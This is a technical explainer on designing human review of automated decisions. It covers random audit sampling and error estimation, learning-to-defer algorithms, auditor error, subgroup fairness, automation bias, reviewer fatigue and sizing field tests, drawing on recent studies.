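An audit sample is a random selection of automatic decisions that the service sends to a reviewer. The service selects cases at random, with a set probability for each band, such as 1 in 40. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for estimating error rates exactly when the right answer is known for only some cases. Among cases that look alike in the records, selection must be unrelated to the right answer, and every kind of case must have a real chance of selection. Random selection meets the first condition, and a minimum selection probability in every band meets the second.

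As in the pilot, the reviewer should not see the system's output, including the risk score and the band. The service should store each case's probability of being drawn, because the bands and rates may change later.

To estimate the total number of errors, the service weights each error it finds by the inverse of the drawing probability:

$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_{i \in \text{audit}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i},$$

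where $e_i$ is 1 if the decision on case $i$ was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of drawing that case. An error from a band sampled at 1 in 40 counts as 40 errors. The table shows a possible result for the 9,100 automatic decisions that remain when specialists and seniors share the reviews.

| Band | Automatic decisions | Audited | Drawing probability | Errors found | Estimated errors |
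|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6,000 | 150 | 1/40 | 2 | 80 |
| B | 2,500 | 100 | 1/25 | 4 | 100 |
| C | 600 | 50 | 1/12 | 8 | 96 |
| Total | 9,100 | 300 | | 14 | 276 |

The expected number of errors is 250, so the estimate of 276 is fairly close. Without weights, the estimate would be too high, at about 425 errors (14 in 300 cases, or 4.7%), because the sample contains too many cases from band C.

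### What 300 audits show and what they cost

Suppose the service instead uses all 300 audits on band A and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The service can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. There could still be up to about 60 errors a week among the band's 6,000 cases.

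In the example, the true rate in band A is 1%, so a typical audit would find three errors. The upper limit would then be about 2.6%, or roughly 155 errors a week. Lowering the limit to 0.5% would require auditing 600 cases and finding no errors.

If the 300 audits displace specialist reviews in band C, where the shadow price λ is 0.07 errors per review, they lead to 21 more errors that week. Letting the specialists' verdicts replace the system's decisions in band A would add another six, because specialists are less accurate than the system there. The system's decision should therefore stand until someone confirms that it was wrong.

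How often to pay this price depends on how often faults arise and how much harm they do. Let $C$ be the cost of an audit in errors, $m$ the number of weeks between audits, $f$ the chance that a fault begins in a given week, and $D$ the number of errors it adds each week until the service finds it. A fault lasts $m/2$ weeks on average before the next audit, so the weekly loss is roughly

$$\frac{C}{m} + \frac{fDm}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } m = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{fD}}.$$

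Suppose that about once a year a fault raises the error rate in band A from 1% to 3%, which adds 120 errors a week. With $C = 21$, the best interval between audits is about four weeks, and the combined loss is about 10 errors a week. Auditing weekly would raise the loss to 22, and auditing yearly would raise it to about 60. The calculation assumes that one audit reveals the fault and that the service can fix it at once. An audit of 300 cases would find about nine errors instead of three, which is usually enough to reveal the fault.

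Doing 75 audits a week takes as much specialist time as doing 300 every four weeks, and it reveals a severe fault sooner. Specialists can also leave audits for a quiet hour, since the automatic decision has already taken effect. If they have unused slots, the audits don't displace any reviews. The service still needs to include cases from its busy periods, or it will miss faults that appear only then.

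### Spot checks that move the threshold

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use random checks to set the review threshold. Their simplest method reviews every case whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checks each of the others with a small fixed probability. They aim to keep the share of the system's errors that escape review at a target $\alpha$.

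The threshold moves only when a review finds an error. With a target of 20%, a spot-check probability of 5% and a step size of 0.005, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.075, so more cases go to review. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. The increase is larger mainly because each error found by a spot check represents 20 errors, most of which nobody saw.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape stays close to the target no matter how the data change. With these settings and the example's 475 errors a week, that share would be within 4.6 percentage points of the target after ten weeks and within 0.9 points after a year. In one test, GPT-5.4 judged 7,040 chatbot responses to unsafe requests, and the method kept the share of errors that escaped, as measured against human ratings, close to its target.

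The guarantee does not ensure that the team has time for the reviews. In the worked example, letting only 20% of errors escape would take about 3,125 reviews a week, covering bands C, D and E and most of B. A team with 800 slots can use the spot checks to measure how many errors escape, but it cannot make that number as low as it likes.

Gibbs and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast any method can learn under these conditions. In the worst case, the shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. In the usual situation, where every answer is visible, halving it takes four times as many.

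### Learning from a congested queue

A service without a pilot has to learn the system's accuracy from the reviews it orders. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a study from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, examines this problem for a language model backed by experts. Each query arrives with the model's answer and a confidence level. The service learns the right answer only if it defers the query to the experts, who must first work through the queue ahead of it.

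Their algorithm, KL-PBD, acts on a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. For each confidence level $j$, let $N_j$ be the number of completed reviews and $\hat h_j$ the share of those answers that were right. Over a planned total of $T$ queries, the estimate is the lowest accuracy $q$, no higher than $\hat h_j$, that satisfies

$$N_j\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h_j, q) \le \log T + \log\log T.$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how poorly a true accuracy of $b$ would explain an observed accuracy of $a$. With $T$ = 100,000, a level with ten right answers out of ten gets an estimate of only 25%, and a level with a hundred out of a hundred gets 87%. A level with no completed reviews gets zero.

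KL-PBD then computes the best policy for the current backlog as if these estimates were correct. The policy defers a query if the estimate for its level is below a threshold that depends on the queue. Queries at levels with little evidence therefore tend to go to the experts, but less so when the queue is long.

#### The regret bounds

Regret here is the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies and faces the same queue. With $K$ confidence levels, Saketos and colleagues prove two bounds:

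$$O\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\gamma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde O\bigl(\sqrt{KT}\bigr).$$

The first bound applies when, for every backlog and at every time, each level's accuracy is either exactly at the threshold or at least $\gamma$ away from it. The second bound holds without that condition, and its tilde means it omits logarithmic factors. Under both bounds, the regret per query shrinks towards zero as queries accumulate. The paper also proves lower bounds showing that no algorithm can do much better in general.

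The bounds describe how regret grows but are too loose to predict its size. With the main experiments' settings, the first term alone in the full version of either bound exceeds 5,000, while KL-PBD's measured regret was between 100 and 452.

#### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

The experiments used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (NuminaMath) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedMCQA). The model answered each question 20 times, and the confidence level was the number of answers that agreed with the chosen one. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each query in the queue. The experts completed a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue held at most eight queries.

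The table gives the average regret after 100,000 queries. The greedy version uses the observed accuracy instead of the pessimistic estimate. The last column shows the regret of a policy that never learns and treats, say, 60% agreement as 60% accuracy.

| Model and dataset | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Score taken at face value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
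| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

A regret of 100 is equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers, or one per thousand queries. KL-PBD had lower regret than the greedy version in all six tests, but in two of them it did worse than accepting the score as given. KL-PBD+, a less conservative variant, had the lowest regret in every test.

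Learning mattered most on the medical questions, where agreement between answers was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 of its answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. When experts were slower, algorithms that ignored the queue had more than 200 times the regret of KL-PBD+ on the same questions.

The greedy version can trust a level too early, because a few lucky answers at the start are enough to permanently stop reviews of that level. In 100 runs with a third model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and runs that deferred fewer queries tended to have higher regret.

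The study assumes that experts are always right. It also draws its queries at random from a fixed dataset, so the model's accuracy at each level never changes. Once KL-PBD has enough evidence to accept a level's answers, it largely stops collecting more evidence, so a later fall in accuracy could go unnoticed. A service that uses the algorithm would still need random audits to detect drift.

### When the auditor is wrong

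Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor makes no errors. In band A, the specialists are wrong on 3% of cases and the system on 1%. If their errors are independent and there are two possible answers, they disagree on 3.9% of cases. An audit of 300 cases would produce about 12 disagreements, and the system would be wrong in only about three of them. Counting all 12 as system errors would make the system's error rate look about four times as high as it is.

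If the service knows how often its auditors err, it can correct for this. Let $q$ be the share of disagreements, and let $k$ and $b$ be the auditor's rates of correcting errors and spoiling right answers, as in the formula for the gain from review. The system's error rate is then

$$p = \frac{q-b}{k-b}.$$

With $q$ = 3.94%, $k$ = 97% and $b$ = 3%, the correction gives the true error rate of 1%. If the service took $b$ to be 2.5%, it would get 1.5%, so when errors are rare, a small mistake in $b$ can change the result a lot. Sending the 12 disagreements to a senior reviewer is safer, but it uses time that could have avoided about three errors elsewhere, at the highest value of senior time, 0.27 avoided errors per case.

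The audit still misses errors that the specialist and the system share. If specialists repeat half of the system's mistakes, an audit of 300 cases that finds no errors can only rule out an error rate above 2%, which would be 120 errors a week in band A. The service should therefore also send seniors a random share of the cases where the specialist and the system agree, or check those cases against later evidence such as a biopsy or a chargeback.

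An auditor's error rate can also depend on the mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies each. People whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than people with a balanced set. The exploratory analysis suggests that people with the uneven set had expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. Posts from band A might be almost all harmless, so the service should measure its auditors' errors on batches with a similar mix.

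The right answer for some cases is never known. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers neurological patients whose treatment determined whether anyone could observe their recovery. It evaluates models separately on patients whose outcome is certain and on those for whom only experts' guesses are available. A review service can likewise report errors confirmed by outside evidence separately from those based on a reviewer's opinion.

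### Training with fewer expert answers

Training a router usually requires every reviewer's answer to every training case. With 40 reviewers and 1,000 cases, that means 40,000 judgements. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs at most one expert's answer per case, which would cap the total at 1,000.

The method keeps a set of candidate routing rules that fit the data almost as well as the best one. For each case, it picks an expert at random and measures how much the candidates' losses differ for that expert. The larger the difference, the more likely it is to query the expert. If there is no difference, it queries nobody. It then weights each answer by the inverse of its probability of selection, as in an audit. In the experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries.

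The method requires the service to already have the right answer to each training case. It therefore reduces the work needed to learn what each reviewer is good at, but does not help find the system's errors among automatic decisions.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a router without a separate training set and lets the pool of experts change from case to case. The router gets feedback only on whether the decision-maker it chose was right, so it sometimes chooses at random to keep learning about the others. Under some technical assumptions, its total regret grows with $T^{2/3}$, so eight times as many cases bring four times the regret. But the method also needs feedback on every automatic decision, which a review service would have only if someone checked those cases.

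### Splitting the audit by subgroup

A service should split its audit results by group, as it does with its pilot results. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a model abstain on uncertain cases can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as average accuracy improves. One reason, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), is that a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

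Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) found in *The Margin Knows the Background* that the choice of confidence score matters, but that no score is best everywhere. They tested three image models on photographs of land and water birds, some against the wrong background, and set one threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of cases. With a score based on the gap between the model's top two answers, the share answered in the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. A score based on the top answer alone cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the top-answer score raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points.

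A service can count how many cases from each group go to review without knowing any right answers, but differences in these counts do not prove unfair treatment. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), on software that predicts pupils' answers, found abstention rates of 19% to 22% for every gender category, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to harder questions. Measuring gaps in error rates requires right answers, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against using only the cases where past decisions revealed them.

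Suppose 300 of the 6,000 cases in band A are in a rare language, and the system gets 12% of them wrong. It makes 36 errors there and 24 in the other 5,700 cases, so the band's error rate is still 1%. A random audit of 300 cases would include only about 15 in the rare language, with a one-in-seven chance of finding no errors among them. If the service instead audits 150 cases from each group, it should find about 18 errors in the rare language. Since it audited half of those cases, it counts each error twice, which gives the correct estimate of about 36.

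That finding would change the routing. If specialists who read the language err on 3% of these cases, each review prevents an average of 0.09 errors, compared with 0.07 in band C. Moving 300 reviews a week from band C to cases in the rare language would therefore prevent six more errors a week.

Small groups need separate sampling, and a service can combine several weeks of audits to collect enough cases from each. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its cases, but even with no errors in 25 cases, the 95% interval for the error rate reaches 13%. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that broad categories can hide differences between the smaller groups within them, so auditing only the broad categories is not a substitute.

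The router may not need to know who belongs to which group. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) use patients' sex, age or race to train and evaluate their system, but not to decide individual cases. The audit records still need to include this information. A service could then set a separate error limit for each group and choose a review threshold that keeps errors within those limits, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes. The paper does not test this, and a small team may be unable to meet every limit at once.

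## Present cases so that reviewers add independent judgement

In the worked example's pilot, specialists misjudge 12% of band D cases when they don't see the system's output. If the review screen showed the output, specialists might defer to it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, regardless of who was right. They would then correct the system's errors in 13.2% of cases instead of 26.4%, and introduce errors in 4.2% instead of 8.4%. Review would reduce the error rate by 9 percentage points instead of 18, and the service would make 36 more errors a week.

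Deferring to the system would help in band D only if specialists were more than three times as likely to defer when the system was right as when it was wrong. In band A deferring does help, because the system is usually right when it and a specialist disagree. But a router sends reviewers the cases on which the system is weakest, so trust they built up on easy cases can mislead them.

### Following the system's answer or dismissing it

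Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, which matches the system's error rate in band D. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

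Newer experiments have found smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at the US military academy and members of the public wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. After adjustment for other differences, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing AI advice. Across 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting 29 wrong judgements and making 38 correct ones wrong. The reported bias rate of 7% is those 38 as a share of all assessments, including the ones with correct advice, so it understates how often the experts followed wrong advice.

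In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect (9.6 for students). On these figures, the feedback would improve average accuracy unless the AI was wrong on more than about 74% of cases, or about 58% for students.

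Expertise and a real stake in the task seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four of those used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Expertise does not always prevent the bias, however, since Dratsch's radiologists were also experts reading mammograms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. A review form should therefore make overruling the system as quick as agreeing with it.

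Reviewers can also dismiss good advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of these overrides may have been mistaken, although treatment could also have cleared some clots.

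The fall in rejections may mean that the radiologists learned when to trust the AI, or that they checked it less as their monthly workload nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful reviewer can misuse a good system through correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. If a reviewer and the system both flag a scan because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

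Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz reported this error in a 2023 experiment with professional radiologists. The full dataset covers 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), 159 of the radiologists each read 60 cases in the main design, 15 with AI assistance only, 15 with clinical history only, 15 with both and 15 with neither. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the predictions and their own information.

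Later work has built on that experiment. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants received qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities and still put weight on their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate. *OmniMechanism Design* reuses the X-ray data to choose for each case between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, so the routing decision also determines whether the radiologist sees the AI's output.

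*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much independence matters with the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both always respond to the same feature of the same scan, the second flag adds nothing, and a doctor who treats the flags as independent will put the chance at 83.1% when it is still 6.5%.

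#### A model of what AI assistance adds

Their model splits the effect of assistance into two parts. Let $H$ be the reviewer's information and $A$ the AI's. With squared error as the loss,

$$\text{gain from assistance} = v(A \mid H) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta^{\star} - \hat\delta)^2\bigr].$$

The first term, $v(A \mid H)$, is the loss that a perfect reasoner would avoid by adding the AI's information to the reviewer's. The second is the error in combining the two, measured as the average squared gap between that reasoner's estimate, $\delta^{\star}$, and the reviewer's actual estimate, $\hat\delta$. Assistance does harm when the second term exceeds the first.

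For correlation neglect, the model gives an exact answer. The reviewer and the AI each average a number of equally noisy clues about some quantity, such as the cost of a repair. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision of their information, which here is simply the number of clues each has, and let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. If the reviewer already has a share $\omega$ of the AI's clues but treats them all as new, the expected loss is

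$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\omega\tau_A}{T^2}, \qquad T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A.$$

Suppose the reviewer has eight clues, the AI has four, and the prior knowledge is worth two clues. The table scales the losses so that the reviewer alone has a loss of 100. The AI alone would have a loss of 167.

| AI clues the reviewer already has | Value of the AI's information | Error in combining | Loss with assistance |
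|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 4 | 28.6 | 0 | 71.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 16.7 | 8.5 | 91.8 |
| 3 of 4 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 102.0 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 12.2 | 112.2 |

In the third row, the AI has a clue that the reviewer lacks, yet showing its estimate makes the reviewer worse. The model proves that if at most half of the AI's clues are redundant, assistance always helps. Above half, it helps only when

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\omega - 1).$$

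With three-quarters overlap, the AI's estimate in this example is worth showing only if the AI has more than five clues. Above about 9.2 clues, the AI alone does better than the assisted reviewer.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. But their model limits the AI to the clues it can access. If the records contain only eight clues, six of which the reviewer knows, the AI can never reach 9.2 clues. The assisted reviewer then scores 92.6 and the AI 100, where lower is better, so the reviewer stays useful as long as some evidence never enters the records.

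The model is theoretical, has no data behind it, and describes only one mistake. It assumes that reviewers know how accurate the AI is, but the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. Its advice to build systems that supply what reviewers lack, and to show reviewers which of the system's evidence is new to them, is still sensible.

### An AI that agrees or an AI that corrects

If an AI often contradicts its users, they may stop trusting it and ignore its corrections. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. Otherwise, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of cases where they are confident and the AI agrees with them, out of all cases where they are confident.

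Suppose that on the uncertain cases a person is wrong 40% of the time and the AI 20%. If the AI agrees with the person on 80% of the confident cases, the error rate on the uncertain cases is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%. If it agrees on only half of the confident cases, the error rate is 30%, although its advice on the uncertain cases is just as good.

The paper proposes training one AI to agree with people on cases where they are confident and another to be right on cases where they are not, then showing the answer from whichever AI is more confident. In a test on photographs of objects and dog breeds, people alone were right 65.1% of the time.

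| AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single AI trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between the two specialist AIs | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching system produced the best team, but the team did not achieve complementarity, because the system alone would have been right 7.5 points more often. The people were also simulated. Their answers and confidence came from a pilot with 4,644 annotations, and the model of trust determined when they followed the AI, so the test cannot show that real people behave this way.

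In this model, an AI that agrees with reviewers does little harm because confident people never change their minds. In a real service, an AI that repeats a reviewer's confident mistake may reinforce it. An AI trained to echo specialists also no longer provides a second opinion, so comparing its answers with theirs stops being a useful way to choose which cases go to seniors. A routed service can avoid the trade-off by hiding the AI's answer until the specialist has decided.

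### Missing rare problems

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering prevalence alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target. Professionals show the effect too, and the real prevalence in cancer and baggage screening is far below 1%.

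Routing partly protects reviewers from this effect, because problems are more common among the cases it selects. The auditors of band A are the most exposed, and any problems they miss would make the system look safer than it is.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student completed a control block of 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T, and a similar block with 50 extra test trials that gave feedback. For about half the students, the extra trials all contained a T and were scattered through the block. For the others, the extra trials came together in the middle of the block, and half of them contained a T.

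Both arrangements significantly raised detection on the real trials, and by amounts that did not differ significantly. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students took 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76 to correctly report that there was no T. Later experiments showed that the benefit depended on how often the test targets resembled the real ones. It came from making targets seem more common, rather than from feedback alone.

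This is why feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. Feedback on ordinary cases repeatedly confirms that nothing is wrong, so telling auditors they were right after every harmless post could make them miss more harmful ones.

### Tiring on hard cases

A router removes the easy cases that might otherwise give reviewers a rest. None of the experiments above followed reviewers through a shift of only hard cases, so they don't measure how fast accuracy falls. The closest evidence is from *Stuck on Suggestions*, which tested time pressure. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements about as often with time pressure as without it, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure.

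A service can measure fatigue by giving specialists test cases with known answers early and late in their shifts. If specialists normally get 12% of these cases wrong, the team as a whole would need to review about 340 early and 340 late for a rise of five percentage points in the error rate to equal two standard errors.

If fatigue raised every error rate by half, a late review would avoid 0.06 fewer errors in band D and 0.04 fewer in band C, so specialists should then review band D first. A late review in band C would still avoid 0.03 errors, so stopping early would help only if it kept specialists fresher for later cases.

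### Comparing the practical choices

Each remedy takes time that specialists would otherwise spend on band C, where they avoid 0.07 errors per slot. The table starts from direct assignment, in which specialists use 800 slots a week to avoid 100 errors. It assumes that deferring to the automated score reduces the gain by the same proportion in every case. The time each choice takes is invented.

| Choice | Errors added by lost reviews | What it must achieve to break even |
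|---|---:|---|
| Judge first, then see the output (10% longer per case) | 5.1 | Stop specialists giving way on 5% of disagreements |
| Read the system's reasons (10% longer per case) | 5.1 | Cut specialists' error rate by 0.7 points |
| Add 30 planted test cases | 2.1 | Cut it by 0.3 points |
| Limit the pace to 90% of normal | 5.6 | Cut it by 0.8 points |
| Mix in 75 easy cases | 5.3 | Cut it by 0.7 points |

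Having specialists judge each case before they see the system's output is the best-supported option. It keeps their error rate close to the pilot's, and it records disagreements that a senior can settle. Studies that asked for a first judgement found much less harm from wrong advice than Dratsch's study did, but they used different tasks and readers, so they don't prove that the order reduced the harm. Specialists who later see the output should not simply be free to switch to its answer, because in bands C, D and E they are right more often than the system when the two disagree.

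Another option is to hide only the unreliable predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm from automation bias overall but more false negatives. Clinicians may take a missing warning as reassurance. Nearly every prediction in a routed queue is doubtful, so it is simpler to hide them all until the reviewer has made a first judgement, and reviewers then can't infer anything from a missing prediction.

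Showing reviewers the system's reasons by default is harder to justify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Facts that the reviewer can check are more promising than arguments for a verdict. For instance, a fraud specialist could see that an account's address changed yesterday without seeing that the system rates the payment as safe. Even the wording of a simple prompt matters. *The message matters* found that changing a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers.

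Planting cases takes little effort, and airports already do it. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags. Screeners find out about each one immediately afterwards, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. In an audit of 300 posts with three violations, adding 30 planted violations would raise the share of posts with violations from 1% to 10%. The planted violations should cover every kind that matters, since practice on one target may not help with another.

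Limiting specialists' pace and mixing in easy cases have weaker support. An hourly limit makes sense if the service's own tests show that accuracy falls with speed. The audits the service already needs can supply the easy cases without extra work. Spreading 75 audits through the week gives every specialist some band A cases, but too many harmless cases would make specialists more likely to miss harmful ones, which planted cases are meant to prevent.

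### Review as training

A review can prevent an error on the current case, teach the reviewer, and supply a correction that improves the system. Heydari (2026) calculates how the last two benefits change the best use of limited review time in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*.

In the model, four cases arrive in each of 30 periods. Every case passes through three stages, each with its own AI and specialist, and succeeds only if all three stages are correct. The organisation can review one stage of one case per period, and the model counts each review as a loss of 0.083 successful cases. At first, each AI errs 40% of the time and each specialist corrects 40% of the errors they review. A review has a 25% chance of raising the specialist's skill by one level, and a successful correction has an 80% chance of improving the AI.

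Suppose the first specialist now corrects 90% of errors and the first AI errs on 25% of cases, while the other two stages have not improved. A review is useful immediately only if it corrects an error and the other two stages are right. The chance of that is

$$0.25 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.081$$

at the first stage, but only $0.40 \times 0.40 \times 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.072$ at either of the others. With 20 periods left, the best policy nevertheless reviews one of the weaker stages, because improving it will help more later cases. Neither review would cover its cost on the current case alone.

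The best policy that responds to actual progress produces 29.15 successful cases after costs and discounting, compared with 26.30 for choosing stages at random and 26.62 for the best schedule fixed in advance. A simple rule achieves almost all of this gain by reviewing the stage with the least accurate AI and breaking ties in favour of the better specialist. It stops reviewing once all the AIs reach their ceiling, with a separate check for the last period.

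Most of the benefit of adapting requires the AI to learn. If only people learn, adapting adds less than 0.001 cases over the fixed schedule, compared with 1.04 if only the AI learns and 2.53 if both do. Human practice still has value, but the fixed schedule benefits from it too. These results use invented learning rates and assume that nobody forgets anything and that the organisation always knows everyone's current skill. A real service would have to estimate learning rates and skill levels from its reviews.

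The same reasoning can justify giving good cases to a trainee. If a new specialist errs on 20% of band D instead of 12%, 100 reviews there produce eight extra errors. If the practice lowers the trainee's error rate by one percentage point on 160 reviews a week, it prevents 1.6 errors a week and offsets the extra eight in five weeks.

Assistance can also make people perform worse without it. Heydari cites a field experiment in which students did better while using a standard GPT-4 interface but worse than a control group once they lost access. A version with guidance designed by teachers largely prevented this harm. In another of Heydari's examples, assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 and unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. Augmentation, the difference between the two, still rises from 10 to 15. A service can notice a decline in unaided performance by recording each specialist's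 judgement before showing them the system's output.

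## Test the combined system in the field

The service in the worked example expects 340 errors a week once specialists and senior reviewers share the reviews. That forecast is based on pilot judgements, but a running service also has queues, tired reviewers and software faults, so it should compare the routed system with the alternatives on live cases. The table assumes that the service currently uses specialists only.

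| Way of working | Errors per week | Reviews per week | What the comparison shows |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Routed system | 340 | 900 | – |
| System alone | 475 | 0 | Whether reviews help |
| Specialists alone | 438 | 10,000 | Whether the system helps |
| Current practice | 367 | 800 | Whether the change is worth making |
| Same reviews, random cases | 470 | 900 | Whether choosing cases helps |
| Same reviews, riskiest cases first | 340 | 900 | Whether predicting reviewers' errors helps |

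The last two rows are capacity-matched baselines. In the final row, seniors take the 100 riskiest cases and specialists take the next 800. The router happens to pick these same cases, so the test needs both baselines.

The service has to estimate the figure for specialists alone from a random sample. This comparison is easier in European mammography, because double reading is already standard there.

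The test should count errors, weight them by harm, and record how long cases wait and how many minutes reviewers spend. Delay can be the main outcome. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a hospital that used an AI score to speed up the evaluation of women at high risk and measured success by time to diagnosis.

### How large the test must be

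If the service assigns cases at random to two ways of working with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases in each arm. Telling the routed system from random selection (3.4% against 4.7%) takes about 3,600 cases per arm. Telling it from current practice (3.4% against 3.67%) takes about 73,000 per arm, or 15 weeks of the service's entire volume, with a right answer for every case.

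A paired comparison takes much less work, because the router and current practice treat most cases alike. They differ on only 200 cases a week. Routing moves 100 cases in band E from specialists to seniors and 100 in band C from the system to specialists. If the service obtains both decisions and the right answer for those 200 cases, it should find 27 fewer errors under routing in one week, with a standard error of about 7. The extra work is reading the 100 band E cases with specialists and finding the right answers.

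Pairing cannot measure effects on queues or fatigue, since both policies run under the same conditions. To measure those effects, the service can alternate the policies by week or assign them to separate teams. If both policies shared one queue, a backlog from one would also delay the other's cases.

### The MASAI trial

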